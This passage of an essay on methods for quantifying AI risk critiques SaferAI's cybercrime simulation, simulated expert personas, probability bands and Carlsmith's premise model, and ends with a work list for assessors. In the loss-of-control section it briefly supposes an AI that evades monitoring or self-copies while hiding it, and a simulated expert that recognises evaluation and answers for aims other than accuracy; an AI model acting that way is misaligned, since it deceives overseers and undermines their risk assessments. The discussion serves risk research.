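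The simulation also handles dependence only partly, because it still draws the factors independently within each expert's ranges. Suppose an expert thinks there will be either 100 attackers with a 5% success rate or 300 with a 15% rate, at even odds. If each attacker tries once, independent draws give an average of 200 × 10% = 20 successful attacks, but the expert's view implies (5 + 45) ÷ 2 = 25. Higher success rates probably attract more attackers, so ignoring this dependence is likely to make the totals too low.

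Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

The use of simulated experts needs the clearest warning. SaferAI describes this use openly, and it published the personas and a comparison with humans. But where it summarizes its main findings, it reports that risk rose in seven of nine scenarios without mentioning that an AI supplied the estimates for eight of the nine. Under principle 6, that warning belongs beside the result.

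Five personas are not five independent experts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, they are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent experts under the formula for forecasters who share information. SaferAI also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score to define the 2025 level of AI, so the model was partly estimating how useful it would be to criminals.

### Would it be better to ask for the total?

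In the discussion under *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argued that SaferAI would get a better estimate of annual damage by asking experts for it directly. An expert estimating the total can consider that profitable attacks attract more criminals, that defenders spend more as losses grow, and that AI helps companies find their own weaknesses. A model with fixed factors leaves these effects out, and experts can agree with every factor but still reject the total it produces.

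SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. It cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers, but conceded that its own way of combining the parts might cancel out the benefit of asking narrow questions.

The dispute is much the same as the one over Carlsmith's premises, and it arises partly because the two sides have different goals. A model with parts shows defenders where an attack is most likely to fail. A direct answer can't show that, even if it is more accurate. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of answer and use the direct ones to calibrate the model. This seems right, since asking one extra question takes little time.

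### Bands instead of exact probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious method, adapted from risk assessment in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace a path from a feature of an AI system to a harm, then place the harm's severity and likelihood in broad bands, often spanning about a factor of ten. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. For each path, assessors must also record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, known biases, and how far the result depends on the critical assumptions.

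A band from 1% to 10% contains Carlsmith's 5%, Bates's 1.6%, the MTAIR model's 9.15% and the tournament experts' 3% for extinction, although these estimates concern different events. The band is also as wide as the swings in Carlsmith's own estimate, so he could defend it even as his estimate changes.

The loss of precision matters most to someone comparing costs with benefits. For extinction, the band covers 80 million to 800 million expected deaths. Bands also exaggerate small differences at their edges, since 9.9% and 10.1% fall in different bands.

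Probability bands work badly in a long chain of premises. If an assessor puts each of six premises between 10% and 100%, the product could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 100%. A band is therefore reasonable for reporting a final figure, or for one step that nobody can estimate well, but using bands for every input works poorly.

### Transferring the method to loss of control

SaferAI designed its method to cover loss of control over AI as well as misuse. The table repeats the six steps for that purpose.

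| Step | What carries over | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Combining an actor, a target and a method, with an AI system as the actor | No catalogue of typical steps, and no record of which scenarios are common |
| Decompose | Opportunities × chance of success × harm | Little, although the steps are conjectures |
| Set a baseline | Almost nothing | Without AI, the risk is zero |
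| Pick indicators | Tests of whether an AI can copy itself or evade monitoring | An AI that can do these things may not try, and one that would try may hide it |
| Estimate the added risk | The IDEA protocol and three-point estimates | Few incidents to anchor the answers |
| Combine | Monte Carlo analysis | Nothing in the calculation itself |

The missing baseline is the most serious problem. SaferAI reports most of its results as multiples of the risk without AI, but any multiple of a zero baseline is zero. It noticed a similar problem within cybercrime. If no amateur has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so experts have to invent absolute numbers.

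An assessor could use last year's AI as the baseline instead. Experts might then agree that this year's systems are three times as likely to escape control. But that could mean a rise from 0.001% to 0.003% or from 5% to 15%, and only the second would alarm most governments.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts and finds similar gaps. Cybersecurity has the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques, but nobody has built an equivalent for loss of control, so modellers cannot easily tell how much of the risk their scenarios cover. Workshop participants thought many current methods might give only a lower bound. The paper also warns that data on attacks without AI will become scarcer as attackers adopt AI, so even cybercrime may gradually lose its baseline.

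A capable AI simulating an expert might recognise that it is being evaluated and give answers that serve some aim other than accuracy. This worry is much more serious for questions about whether systems like it could escape human control than for questions about the cost of ransomware. For loss of control, AI answers should be reported, if at all, in a separate column beside the human ones.

SaferAI has changed its plans for studying loss of control. It wrote in its post that it would later apply the method to that subject, but in the comments a team member describes the work as "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

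Touzet and colleagues studied five other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all of them combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against the worst events. Engineers cannot yet give such guarantees for AI, because developers train these systems instead of designing each part, and nobody fully understands how they work inside.

Applying EPA's standards to part of an estimate still seems worthwhile. An assessor could model the chain of events numerically up to the first countable harm, and use a band for what follows. The numerical model could stop at the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law, which Jackson and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Incidents and near misses below that threshold could inform the early steps.

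The probabilities Carlsmith gives his first four premises multiply to 13.5%. If an assessor would commit only to a band of 10% to 100% for premise 5 (that nearly everyone loses power), the chance of disempowerment lies between 1.4% and 13.5%. Reporting that range is less impressive than reporting 5.4%, the result with Carlsmith's own estimate for premise 5, but it shows the reader which part of the range comes from a step without data.

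### What the EU asks for

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, already asks signatories that develop the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for modeling systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the phrase and that experts disagree on what it means. If one developer submitted a simulation like SaferAI's and another submitted a table of bands, a regulator would have no agreed standard for choosing between them.

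EPA left "adequate" data undefined too, but it added eight conditions that a reviewer could check. The EU could also set checkable conditions without choosing a method. For example, it could require that outsiders can reproduce each result and that developers show how dependence between inputs affects it.

One argument against waiting for better methods is that flawed estimates can still identify important risks. SaferAI compares its models to the first large probabilistic study of nuclear reactor safety, which American regulators published in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979. The study had nevertheless identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of risk, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident that year. The comparison is somewhat generous to AI risk models, since engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail.

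### A work list

Both lists begin with the wording of the questions because fixing it later means asking everyone again, whereas an author can redo a calculation at any time.

For a premise model such as Carlsmith's:

1. Fix the event, the date and the causes it covers, with an observable test for disempowerment and the value judgement kept separate.
2. Mark the point in the chain where evidence from incidents runs out, and decide whether to use a band from there on.
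3. Start a log of assumptions, with the evidence for each and the news that would trigger a revision. Jackson and colleagues prefer such triggers to a fixed calendar. For Carlsmith's first two premises, several would already have gone off.
4. Recruit experts for each part of the chain, and publish the disclosure items along with the invitation list.
5. Run the IDEA protocol with three-point estimates. Six premises at five levels of AI ability need 30 sets of answers from each expert, fewer than the 50 in SaferAI's ransomware scenario.
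6. Ask the same experts for the overall probability before they see the product of their answers.
7. Draw whole experts in the simulation, and report the mean under independence, under the actual links between answers, and under complete dependence.
8. Rank the premises by their effect, resample the experts, and publish the number of draws and the seed.
9. Build a second model with a different structure. Workshop participants expected the field to need several, and two models that disagree on the total may still agree on which safety measure helps most.
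10. Register predictions for the early premises, and publish the results even if they are embarrassing.

For a forecast aggregate such as the panel's:

1. Reword the question so that it asks about additional deaths and says when a catastrophe counts as caused by AI.
2. Ask each forecaster for the probability of every AI scenario as well as the risk within it, so that an overall figure can be worked out person by person.
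3. Collect a range from each forecaster, and record the answers they give before any discussion.
4. Add conditional questions about events due within a few years, including safety research and government action, and check each person's answers for consistency.
5. Publish the individual answers under code names, with the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, and the rule for handling zeros.
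6. Give an interval for the median, and use questions with known answers to estimate how far forecasters' errors move together.
7. Repeat the survey after major changes in AI as well as on schedule, with some of the wording unchanged so that readers can see whether opinion has moved.
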